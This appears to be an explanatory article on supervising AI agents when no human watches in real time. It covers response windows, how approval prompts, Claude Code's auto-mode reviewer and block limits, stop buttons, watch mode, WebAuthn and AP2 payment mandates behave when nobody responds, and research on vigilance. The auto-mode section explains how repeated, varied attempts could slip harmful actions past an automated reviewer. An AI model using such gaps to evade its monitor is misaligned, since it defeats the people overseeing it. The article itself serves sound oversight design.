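# Overseeing AI agents when no human is watching in real time

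## What do attended, intermittently supervised and unattended operation mean?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running commands or sending messages, in pursuit of a goal. Most current agents pair a language model with an ordinary program. The model reads the task and writes a request to use a tool, called a tool call, for an action such as opening a file or querying a database. The program carries out the request and returns the result, which the model reads before writing its next request. A turn is the work an agent does from when it starts until it stops, either because it has finished, has a question or has been interrupted by the user. A session is the series of turns that makes up one conversation between user and agent.

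Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the median turn in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds. By January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns ran for more than 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes a few months earlier. These figures cover interactive sessions and exclude jobs that start on a schedule. Few users will watch a turn for 45 minutes, but developers designed many of the safeguards on agents for a person at the screen.

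### The three modes

Two facts about a run settle how closely people supervise it: whether anyone is following it, and how soon someone could act on it.

In attended operation, a person follows the agent's work as it happens and can step in at once. In intermittently supervised operation, a person is reachable and checks the work occasionally or when called. In unattended operation, nobody follows the run or is due to answer during it, and people see the results afterwards, if at all. Railways and shipping have long used "unattended" in much this way, for trains without staff on board and engine rooms without a watchkeeper. Only people count as supervisors here, so a second AI model that checks the agent's actions does not make a run attended.

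The mode applies to a period of time and can change without anyone touching a setting. If a user watches an agent for ten minutes and then goes to lunch, the session moves from attended to intermittently supervised, or to unattended if the user leaves their phone on the desk. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* places the "center of gravity" of software engineering in the intermittent mode, based on a practitioner's impression rather than a count. In this mode, the user hands over a bounded task and stays nearby, able to interrupt but mostly not involved.

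*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which someone can halt or override a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which people study a system's behaviour over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign it. An unattended run has no real-time human oversight. It can still have systemic oversight, which helps prevent later failures but comes too late to stop the current one.

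### Attendance and autonomy

An agent's autonomy is separate from whether anyone is watching it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and treats it as a design decision separate from the agent's capability. Whether an agent is attended depends on the particular run. An engineer can watch every step of an agent that needs no help, while a ten-line script that copies files at 2 a.m. runs unattended but makes no real decisions.

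Laboratory equipment shows the same split. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, contrast a system that runs an instrument around the clock on a fixed protocol with one that coordinates several devices but asks a person to approve every scientific decision. They also warn against using a measure of capability to infer whether an agent can run unattended. Researchers often rate agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in the hours a human would need. Those hours are a proxy for difficulty, so succeeding half the time on five-hour tasks doesn't show that an agent can safely be left alone for five hours.

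Feng and colleagues sort agents into five levels according to the role the user plays.

| Level | User's role | Division of work | User's means of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request | Full control of the workflow |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks, often in parallel | Can edit the plan and take over the agent's work at any time |
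| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works over long stretches and asks for advice and preferences | Can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs credentials or reaches a consequential action | Can approve, refuse or supply what is missing |
| 5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision | Can read activity logs and use an emergency off-switch |

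Their running example varies the user's role but keeps the model, the tools and the request the same. The user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An operator does the research while the agent suggests search queries. An approver confirms the format of the report and supplies a password when the agent reaches a login screen. An observer only receives the report.

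An agent's autonomy level does not indicate whether a person is present. An approver may be at the keyboard or asleep, and an observer may read the logs live, ready to stop the agent, or never open them. The approver may not even be human, since Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, "human or AI". They count light supervision as a form of involvement, so autonomy and attendance overlap in that respect. But a level describes the involvement that developers planned for, and a user may supply more or less of it on any given day.

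*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the levels to 30 widely used agents. It placed browser agents, which start work when a user types a request, at levels 4 to 5. It placed many business agents at levels 3 to 5. These start work when an email arrives or a database changes, and no human takes part while they run. So two products can share a level even though a person is present when one starts and not when the other does.

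### In, on and out of the loop

The older vocabulary of loops has a similar gap. "Loop" comes from control engineering, where it means the cycle of sensing a change and responding to it. *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) traces one of the earliest uses of "out of the loop" to a 1972 patent on automated aircraft control. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recounts how several fields have since used "human in the loop" for different purposes: in aviation the human prevents harm, in debates on autonomous weapons the human authorizes force, and in machine learning the human supplies feedback for training.

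The standard definitions for weapons are based on the human's authority over the weapon. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) describes a human as in the loop if the weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command, on the loop if the weapon can do both by itself but an operator can override it, and out of the loop if it needs no human input. An operator with the authority to override is on the loop even while away from the console. Human Rights Watch recognized this problem and classed some on-the-loop weapons as effectively fully autonomous "because the supervision is so limited".

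Merat and colleagues, writing about cars, define being in, on or out of the loop partly by attention. A driver in the loop controls the car and monitors the situation, while a driver on the loop monitors without physically controlling the car. A driver who isn't monitoring is out of the loop, whether or not their hands are on the wheel. The label shows whether anyone is monitoring, but "out of the loop" covers both a daydreaming driver and a car with nobody in the driver's seat, so it doesn't show how long it would take to get a person back in control.

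### Four steps and a time limit

A person who is farther from the screen or paying less attention takes longer to intervene. To stop an agent from doing harm, they have to notice that something is happening, understand it, decide what to do, and act. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists similar requirements: reviewers need usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, and the authority and ability to change what happens.

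A person can notice a problem only if the evidence appears where they look. Even then, as Zhu and Cai point out, an operator who sees every tool call may overlook the one that matters among hundreds. The person must also understand what they see. Merat and colleagues require a driver to grasp how the situation will develop, and the user of an agent likewise has to work out how a command will affect files or records. Deciding what to do is slow when the person is unsure of the agent's reasons or lacks the authority to halt its work. To act, the person needs a control that works. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of their 30 agents, but found none for four agents that run autonomously. On some business platforms, the only choice was to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment.

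The four steps have to fit inside the response window, the time between the start of the harmful action and the point at which nobody can prevent or undo the harm any longer:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < response window

In the latest revision of the US Department of Defense's autonomous weapons policy, DoD (2023), an "operator-supervised" weapon is one whose operators can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The policy had never contained the phrase "human in the loop", according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which was published before that revision.

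Because the times add up, one slow step can make the supervisor too late. The window on the other side of the inequality depends on the action and its surroundings, and a more diligent supervisor can't widen it. For an email to a customer, the window is practically zero. Such actions seem to be rare. Anthropic had its own model classify almost a million tool calls by the company's customers, and the model judged 0.8% of them irreversible. Reacting quickly to an irreversible action doesn't help. Zhu and Cai call it "notification rather than control" when an agent asks about such an action only after taking it.

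This is a reason to intervene earlier. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls for confirmation before high-impact actions and for undo functions where technically feasible. An approval prompt asks a person to allow or refuse one proposed action and holds it back until they answer. An undo function lengthens the window for reversing an action after it has been taken. Neither is always available, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) doubts that rollbacks and emergency switches will work for agents that act at superhuman speed or take irreversible steps.

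### One deletion in three modes

Suppose a coding agent is tidying an online shop's database. Its user has turned on auto-approve, so its actions go ahead without an approval prompt. The agent mistakes the customer orders table for leftover test data and runs a command to delete it. The database keeps deleted tables for 20 minutes before permanently erasing them, so the response window is 20 minutes. The times in this example are illustrative.

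| Step | User watching | User in a meeting, with a phone | 3 a.m., user asleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 5 seconds | 10 minutes | 4 hours 30 minutes |
| Understand | 20 seconds | 6 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Decide | 5 seconds | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Act | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Total | 1 minute | 23 minutes | 4 hours 47 minutes |
| Table saved? | Yes | No, by 3 minutes | No |

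The watching user sees the command scroll past, recognizes the table's name and restores it with 19 minutes to spare. In the meeting, an alert reaches the user's phone at once, but the user looks only after ten minutes, reads the log on a small screen, and then has to leave the room and open a laptop. The total is 23 minutes, which is too long to save the table. Had the user looked after five minutes, the total would have been 18 minutes, which is short enough. Without an alert, the user would have learned of the deletion only after the meeting. At 3 a.m., just noticing the deletion takes more than thirteen times the whole window, so the last three steps hardly matter.

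The results change with the response window. If the database erases tables immediately, the watching user's one minute is also too long, unless the agent shows its plan well before running the command and the user completes the steps by then. If the company keeps nightly backups for a month, the sleeping user can restore the table in the morning and loses only the orders placed since the last backup. But one action can cause several harms, each with its own response window. The shop may also have been unable to take orders all night, and restoring the backup won't recover those sales.

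### Present but not paying attention

The hardest case to classify is the user who sits in front of the agent's window but reads something else. This person could stop the agent within a minute of looking up, but in the example above, they might take five seconds or forty minutes to notice. Mitchell and colleagues describe a related lapse, "approval fatigue", in which users keep answering prompts but stop paying close attention to what they approve.

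A run is not attended if the user is in the room but not following it. If a sound or message will reliably bring the user's attention back, the run is intermittently supervised, with a shorter delay than if the user were alerted by phone in a meeting. Otherwise, it is unattended for as long as the user's attention is elsewhere. An organization that judges by who was logged in will still count the run as attended, and may hold the user accountable for whatever the agent does. Gaube and colleagues regard this as the most serious kind of oversight failure, where a person is responsible for preventing harm but has no practical ability to do so, while everyone else believes that a human is in control.

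## Which safeguards need someone at the screen?

A safeguard that relies on a person combines that person's input, such as a decision, a password or a press of the stop button, with a rule for what the software does when the person doesn't respond. Attended runs rarely test that rule, but it determines what happens in an unattended run.

When nobody responds to a prompt, the software can wait, refuse the action and carry on, proceed without an answer, or shut the run down. Some systems wait only for a set time, then do one of the other three. A single product can mix these responses. Claude Code waits at some prompts, refuses at others and skips at least one, depending on the action and on how the user started the run.

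### Approval prompts

An approval prompt asks the user to compare one proposed action with what they wanted. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. At a terminal, an ordinary prompt stays open until someone answers it. If the user leaves at 11 p.m. and the agent needs approval at 11:05, work stops until the user returns. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that with these prompts "you can't kick off a large task and walk away".

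In manual mode at a terminal, Claude Code waits for someone to answer when a call needs approval. Developers can also start a headless run, which has no interactive interface, from a script or on a schedule. Claude Code then denies every call that needs approval, unless the developer has allowed it in advance with a rule or connected a program that answers prompts. The agent keeps working after a denial, so it may finish with part of the task missing.

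Claude Code drops at least one prompt when it runs unattended. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews the riskier actions in place of the user, but Claude Code still asks the user the first time the agent tries to read a file outside its assigned folders. In headless and background runs, it allows the read without asking. A developer who saw the prompt while testing at their desk could reasonably, but wrongly, expect the same protection overnight.

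In auto mode, and in the mode that skips nearly all other prompts, Claude Code still shows a prompt in the terminal when a command would delete an important directory, such as the user's home folder. The prompt has a two-minute countdown. If it runs out, Claude Code denies the command and tells the agent what to do instead. Pressing any key stops the countdown, and the prompt then waits for as long as the user needs. After three countdowns have run out in a session, Claude Code immediately denies further deletions of this kind until the user sends a new message. In effect, it uses the user's response, or lack of one, as evidence of whether they are there.

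Several recent changes to Claude Code, listed in its changelog, make it refuse commands instead of waiting for the user's approval (Anthropic, 2026). On November 3, 2026, the developers added a check that asked the user before a command sent their account email address over the network. They then added a setting that turns any prompt the agent would wait on into a denial. On November 9, they narrowed the email check and made it refuse without asking, so that scheduled runs would "no longer stop at its prompt". These changes keep unattended runs going, but a user at the keyboard can no longer approve a refused command on the spot and has to run it themselves or change a rule.

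HubSpot Breeze, which companies use to build agents for sales and customer service, requires approval for actions by default. But Staufer and colleagues found that a Breeze agent started by an automatic trigger can run in the background without approval. An administrator who approved every action during a trial might not realize that adding a trigger can remove the approval step.

### Auto mode's hidden dependence on a person

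Auto mode hands most approvals to an automated reviewer, so prompts are less likely to go unanswered when nobody is at the screen. The original design still needed a person, but only at a point few users would ever reach. The reviewer allows or blocks each action it checks before the action runs. Most file reads, and edits inside the project folder, go ahead without this check. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, new sessions on the company's Pro, Max and Team plans began to use auto mode from August 14, 2026.

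Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that when the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer path. The user doesn't have to do anything, and a mistaken block only makes the agent retry. But if the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code stops the model and turns to the user. Anthropic calls this the backstop against an agent that keeps pushing towards an outcome the user wouldn't want.

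Anthropic explains that any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks but not the total. An agent that alternates between allowed and blocked actions will therefore never reach the limit of three blocks in a row, but it will eventually reach the limit of twenty in total.

A person can distinguish between situations that produce the same count of blocked actions. Suppose an agent tries three times to upload a software package to an unfamiliar server, and the reviewer blocks each attempt. If the server belongs to the user's company, the reviewer lacks context and the user should approve the upload. If the agent took the address from a malicious web page, the user should end the session.

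A headless run has nobody to make that distinction, so in the original design Claude Code terminated the process when it reached either limit. The user lost the rest of the night's work, but terminating the process also prevented the agent from trying again.

Claude Code no longer ends a headless run that reaches a limit. Anthropic now specifies that the action stays blocked and the agent keeps working. The limits are still three and twenty, and interactive sessions still fall back on prompts. A developer can restore a form of that fallback in headless runs by connecting a program that receives permission prompts and, for example, forwards them to someone's phone. Without one, no person or program responds to the pattern of repeated blocks.

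A blocked action stays blocked, so the risk from repeated attempts depends on how often the reviewer makes mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that it lets through 5% of harmful actions and that its errors are independent. An agent that makes three harmful attempts then has a 14% chance of getting at least one past the reviewer (1 − 0.95³), and one that makes twenty has a 64% chance. In practice the errors won't be independent, because the reviewer will probably block an identical command again. But an agent that looks for another path after each block will vary its attempts, so this consistency offers less protection.

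When the reviewer gives no verdict, perhaps because its server has timed out, Claude Code denies the action. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, it can also stop the agent's turn. It therefore looks odd that twenty refusals don't stop the work in a headless run.

### Clarifying questions

An agent asks a clarifying question when the task leaves something open, such as which of two customers named Smith the user meant. The software can refuse a doubtful action and move on, but it can't resolve a question that way. If nobody answers, the agent has to wait, leave that part undone or guess.

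Some coding tools have assumed that a user who doesn't answer quickly is away. In *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026), a developer recounts working with Claude Code on July 9, 2026, and pausing to consider the options it gave him. He was at the computer the whole time, but when he looked back, the agent had picked an option and started the work. This happened three times before he traced it to a new feature that chose for the user after 60 seconds.

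A setting controls this time limit. Classmethod's *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* explains that when time runs out, Claude Code adopts whichever option is selected in the dialog. If the user hasn't touched the dialog, this is the preselected option, so a design decision can depend on how the menu is laid out. Classmethod suggests a longer limit, such as ten minutes, for long automated jobs, or "never" where important decisions are likely.

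Users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, have reported similar trouble. In *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*, one user describes getting up to ten questions at once, some of which took investigation to answer. The time limit expired, the model continued without the answers, and the user lost what they had already written. *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior* reports that the question panel stayed on screen after the limit and still looked usable, but the model ignored anything submitted through it. This fault is worse because the user could believe they had corrected the agent when they hadn't. These are individual complaints, so they show that the failures happen but not how often.

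Auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions explicitly rely on them. The dontAsk mode, a stricter setting for automated pipelines, blocks the tool the agent uses to ask them. Neither mode supplies the missing information, so the agent still has to choose a Smith, and the user may see no sign that there was a choice.

Outside services connected to the agent can also request input, for example through a form. Until October 31, 2026, Claude Code's cloud sessions cancelled these requests without showing them to the user. In headless runs, an unanswered form can make the tool call time out. According to Anthropic, the error message since October 23 has included a statement that no answer came and an instruction not to repeat the call. Without this message, an agent might mistake the missing answer for a broken tool and keep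 trying.

### Stop buttons

A stop button depends on a person to notice the problem and decide to press it. It can't protect an unattended run unless another program is allowed to press it.

Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop a run in four autonomous agents: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n, a tool for connecting business software. Their index also names six platforms whose agents can start in response to an event and finish without human involvement: Glean, Google Gemini Enterprise, IBM watsonx, Microsoft Copilot Studio, n8n and OpenAI AgentKit. IBM watsonx and n8n are on both lists, so an email could start one of their agents at night, and an employee who discovered a problem would find no published instructions for stopping it.

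| Finding in the 2025 AI Agent Index | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No documented way to stop it, although it runs autonomously | 4 |
| Event can start a run with no human involved | 6 |
| Watch mode for critical actions | 5 |
| Command-line agent that asks before sensitive operations, such as file edits | 3 |
| Browser agent that asks only at high-risk steps, such as logins and payments | 4 |
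| Detailed record of actions with visible reasoning | 10 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a usage limit | 12 |

The categories overlap, so the numbers don't add up to 30. The numbers are based on public documentation as of December 31, 2025. The researchers didn't test the agents, and only four of the companies they contacted sent substantive comments, so some agents may have a stop control that isn't documented. Even so, an employee who has never used the control will need documentation when something goes wrong.

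Watching an agent work doesn't always give a person much influence over the result. Staufer and colleagues report that users of two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, can't easily intervene while the agent is carrying out a request.

### Watch mode

OpenAI's watch mode requires the user to supervise the agent continuously while it works on certain sensitive websites, such as email services. If the user switches to another page or stops interacting, the agent pauses.

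Five agents in the index have a watch mode, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Atlas browser and the Opera Neon browser. In watch mode, the agent stops unless the user keeps showing that they are present, whereas with a stop button it keeps working until the user presses it. An overnight task that involves the user's email will therefore stay unfinished until they return.

The software can detect an open page or a moving mouse, but not whether the user is reading. A person on a phone call who scrolls now and then would pass the check. Watch mode can therefore rule out some unattended operation, but it can't establish that a run is attended.

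### Logins and payments

A login page requires a secret or an authority that the user has and the agent lacks. If the user doesn't respond, the agent can't continue, so the safeguard still works in unattended runs. It stops working if the user has stored the password where the agent can use it or has left the browser logged in.

Payment is different because the agent may already have everything it needs to complete a purchase. Staufer and colleagues report that ChatGPT Agent asks for approval at checkout, while Comet proceeds on its own once the user has made a request. A user who asks for a purchase and walks away may therefore return to find it still awaiting approval in ChatGPT Agent but already completed in Comet.

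### The user-presence test

Two technical standards explicitly make a person's presence part of the transaction. The World Wide Web Consortium publishes the older one, Web Authentication (WebAuthn). Browsers and websites use it with specifications from the FIDO Alliance, an industry group, to let people log in with a security key or passkey instead of a password.

To log a user in, the website sends a random challenge, and the browser passes it to an authenticator, such as a USB security key. The authenticator waits for a gesture, typically a touch. It then signs its response with a private key and includes a one-bit flag showing that a user was present. The website checks the signature and the flag. If nobody touches the security key before the time limit, the login fails.

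The test shows very little about the person, since anyone in the room could touch the authenticator. A separate flag indicates whether the authenticator verified the user, for example with a PIN or fingerprint. Neither flag shows that the user understood what they were logging in to do.

A login that requires someone to touch a physical key stops an agent that can only operate software. But the check happens only at login, and websites commonly keep users signed in for hours or days afterward. An agent that shares the browser can act throughout that time with nobody there.

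### Payments without a person present

An early roadmap for version 0.1 of Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) listed support for purchases with a human present. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, also covers purchases that an agent completes after the user has left. It replaces the user's live confirmation with a mandate, a signed digital record of what the user has authorized.

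When the user is present, the agent assembles an order and the merchant returns a signed checkout with the exact contents and price. The user sees this checkout and approves it, which creates a closed mandate for that single transaction. If the user doesn't approve, there is no mandate and the merchant must not complete the sale.

In the human-not-present case, the user instead approves a set of constraints, which form an open mandate. Suppose a user wants a particular pair of running shoes for at most $120, and the shop will restock them overnight. The purchase then works as follows:

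1. Before leaving, the user reviews the constraints on a "trusted surface", an interface that runs ordinary code and doesn't use a language model. The signed open mandates include the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them. The specification recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish.
2. At 3 a.m., the agent finds the shoes for $115 and puts them in a cart. The merchant returns a signed checkout.
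3. The agent uses its own key to sign closed mandates for that checkout. It sends them along with the relevant open ones.
4. The merchant checks that the order fits the user's constraints. The credential provider, which supplies the means of payment, checks the payment in the same way. Both must use ordinary code for these checks.

If the shoes cost $125, the check fails and the merchant returns an error. The agent may not present another open mandate until it receives a rejection of the previous one, which prevents it from buying several pairs on one authorization.

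When the user is absent, the protocol lets the agent make purchases within the constraints, and any purchase outside them fails. Merchants and payment companies can tell whether the user was present, because the agent signs the closed mandate when the user is absent. However, the evidence that a person approved something can be indirect, because the specification lets a verifier rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of the user's own credential. A merchant may therefore have to trust the provider's claim that the user approved.

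Constraints also can't reproduce everything a person does at a checkout. A user looking at the order might notice that shoes for a race would arrive too late. Without that review, the mandate permits the purchase unless the user set a delivery deadline beforehand and the merchant's software can check it. AP2 has users decide earlier, while they are available, but they know less then about what they are buying.

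### Reading output before using it

People also protect themselves by reading an agent's output before acting on it or passing it on. They know what the output is for, which the task may not specify. If nobody reads the output, the consequences depend on where it goes. A draft can sit in a folder indefinitely, but a scheduled job can email a faulty report to customers at 7 a.m.

Software teams often review code through pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague checks before they join the main version. In auto mode, Claude Code's reviewer by default blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved. But it generally allows the agent to send changes directly to any branch of the repository, including the main one, so the same code can reach the main version without human review. A team can prevent this with its repository's own protection rules, which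 still apply.

Users can also set up a review by asking for one. If someone writes "wait until I review before deploying", the automated reviewer blocks deployment until the user lifts the restriction in a later message. The agent can't lift it by deciding that the condition has been met. However, the reviewer rereads the instruction from the conversation each time because Claude Code doesn't store it as a rule, so the instruction may disappear if the program shortens a long conversation to save space. This is most likely in long runs, which users also tend to leave unattended. Anthropic recommends an explicit deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

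### What Article 14 expects of the overseer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The Act classes many systems used in hiring or credit assessment as high-risk, but ordinary coding and shopping agents generally fall outside the article.

The European Commission's *Article 14* and the copy of the text published by activeMind.legal set out what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

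- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and address anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

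*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) interprets the article similarly. The list broadly matches the four steps of noticing, understanding, deciding and acting. But the list describes abilities, and a person who is able to stop a system may be asleep when it needs stopping. Elsewhere, the Act requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it sets no general rule for how quickly those people must respond.

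Article 14 leaves the status of unattended operation uncertain. It specifies a safe state for when someone intervenes to halt the system, but not what the system should do when nobody intervenes. A customer could run a system with an excellent stop button overnight with nobody near it, and would have trouble calling the oversight effective if harm could become irreversible before morning.

The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. The organization using such a system generally can't act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it.

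None of these requirements applies yet. Most of the AI Act's provisions were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed the timetable. The amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the amended *Article 113*, the requirements apply from December 2, 2027, to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, which include hiring and credit. They apply from August 2, 2028, to AI that serves as a safety component in products already subject to EU safety law, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*. The law firm explains that legislators wanted the technical standards and support to be ready before enforcement begins.

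### Safeguards, assumptions and silence

| Safeguard | What it assumes about the person | What happens if nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt at a terminal | They will return and judge the action | Usually waits indefinitely |
| Approval prompt in a headless Claude Code run | They set rules or connected a program to answer | Refuses the action; the agent continues |
| Claude Code's prompt before deleting an important directory | They can answer within two minutes | In auto mode at a terminal, refuses when time runs out; the agent continues |
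| Auto mode's fallback after repeated blocks | They can tell a mistaken reviewer from a misbehaving agent | At a terminal, waits; in a headless run, refuses and continues (originally, shut down) |
| Clarifying question | They know the answer and can give it in time | Waits, or proceeds on a guess after a time limit |
| Stop button | They notice the problem and can reach the control | The run continues |
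| Watch mode | Activity on the page means they are paying attention | Pauses |
| Handing over a login | They alone hold the password | The agent can't get past the login |
| WebAuthn presence test | They can physically touch the authenticator | The login fails |
| AP2 payment, human present | They will check the exact order | No purchase |
| AP2 payment, human not present | Their constraints covered what matters | Proceeds within the constraints; otherwise the purchase fails |
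| Reading the output | They will read it before anyone relies on it | A draft waits; an automatic process uses it unread |

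## Why do people stop noticing errors in machines that usually work?

Many safeguards work only if a person notices that something is wrong. Even a user at the screen can miss a dangerous command, and this is more likely when they have been watching for a long time, when errors are rare, or when they are also doing other work. Psychologists have studied these effects since the 1940s, mostly with radar-like displays, images that people search for a target, and flight simulators.

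### How attention fades over a watch

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had good reason to care, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, recounts how the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

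In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes the test that Mackworth published in 1948. Participants watched a pointer travel around a blank white circle, moving one step each second. They had to report when it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or in only about 1% of its movements. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them.

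Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two hours. Researchers call this the vigilance decrement. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, in later experiments with many other tasks, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. But *The vigilance decrement*, a 2025 review, plots results from three laboratories, and observers in all three were still detecting more than half of the signals at the end.

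In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour break restored performance completely. Another group waited for a telephone message during the watch. Waiting made them worse overall, but they improved sharply when the message came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. A different group was warned to be on high alert while an aircraft on a second display crossed a danger zone, and the warning had no effect. The interruption may therefore have helped more than the encouragement, although the telephone message combined the two. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in performance. For someone supervising an agent, short, frequent breaks look more promising than a reminder to be careful.

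Psychologists disagree about why attention fades. Grier and colleagues (2003) attribute the decline to the limits of effortful attention and reject the view that observers become mindless. Young and Stanton propose in *Attention and automation* that people's attentional capacity shrinks when their work demands too little of it. A supervisor would need rest under the first explanation and more to do under the second. Sharpe and Tyndall (2025) argue in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that perfect vigilance is impossible for people.

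### Failing to see and failing to report

An observer can miss a signal because they can't tell it from the background, or because they have a suspicion but don't report it. Signal detection theory separates the two. It treats each event as giving the observer some amount of evidence, which is higher on average when a signal is present. The observer reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how far apart signals and non-signals are:

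d′ = (average evidence with a signal − average evidence without one) ÷ standard deviation

The figures below illustrate the difference. They assume that evidence follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and averages zero when there is no signal.

| Observer | d′ | Criterion | Signals detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| Later, more reluctant to report | 2 | 2 | 50% | 2% |
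| Later, less able to tell signals apart | 1 | 1 | 50% | 16% |

Both of the later observers miss half the signals, so only their false alarms can be used to tell which one is less sensitive and which is reluctant to report. Clearer evidence on the screen would help the less sensitive observer, while the reluctant one may do better if nobody minds an unnecessary interruption.

In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found that observers became more reluctant to report signals, while Mackworth and Taylor found that they became less sensitive to them. Sensitivity seems to fall more when events come quickly, which may explain some of the conflict. *The vigilance decrement* also raises the possibility that observers stop paying attention for a while. A daydreaming observer reports neither real signals nor false ones, which in the data looks much like reluctance and lower sensitivity combined.

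*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect fewer signals, and detect them more slowly, when harmless background events come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. This suggests that an agent that prints hundreds of routine lines a minute is hard to watch, although log lines carry meaning, unlike the flashes and pointer movements used in such experiments.

### Why rare errors are easier to miss

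In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues varied how often a target appeared in a visual search. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. Unlike the vigilance decrement, it depends on how often targets appear, and it can affect someone who has just started searching.

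People who rarely find a target may stop searching sooner, demand stronger evidence before they call something a target, or look less readily at items that resemble one. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) discuss these possible mechanisms in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains that observers can also develop a habitual bias towards the "no target" response and give it too quickly. A user who has approved 200 harmless prompts could plausibly develop the same habit and press the approve key too quickly.

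Trained professionals also miss rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for airport baggage screeners. Rarity can't explain all of those misses, because a tumour or a well-hidden weapon may be hard to see however often it appears.

Performance may be much worse for the rarest targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an analysis by Mitroff of a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, a group of 30 items. The objects differed, so some of the gap may come from how easy each was to recognize. Still, the result suggests that people who are good at catching common problems can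 miss many of the rare ones in the same stream of work.

Most attempts to fix the problem have failed. Becker and colleagues list several: showing searchers which parts of the image they hadn't looked at, splitting the display in two, and making people wait before answering. Video recording improved detection overall but didn't reduce the effect of rarity. Making people wait resembles a common idea for approval prompts, disabling the button for a few seconds.

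Planting extra targets has worked better. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to search displays of Ls for a letter T, which appeared in one display out of ten. In one block of trials, half of the students also saw 50 extra displays scattered among the real ones, each containing a T and followed by feedback. The others saw 50 extra displays in a single batch midway through, and half of those displays contained a T. Both methods raised detection of the real targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. In an earlier experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, bursts of frequent targets with feedback also improved detection, but false alarms increased.

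A second experiment used two targets, T and O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often that letter was planted. Airports already insert fictitious weapons into X-ray images, mainly to train and monitor staff. If the result carries over to overseeing agents, planting fake file deletions in a supervisor's queue would help the supervisor catch real deletions but might do little to help them catch a misdirected payment.

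### Automation complacency

Mackworth's observers looked for signals themselves, but supervisors of an automated system watch something that is supposed to find or handle problems without their help. That gives them a reason to look elsewhere.

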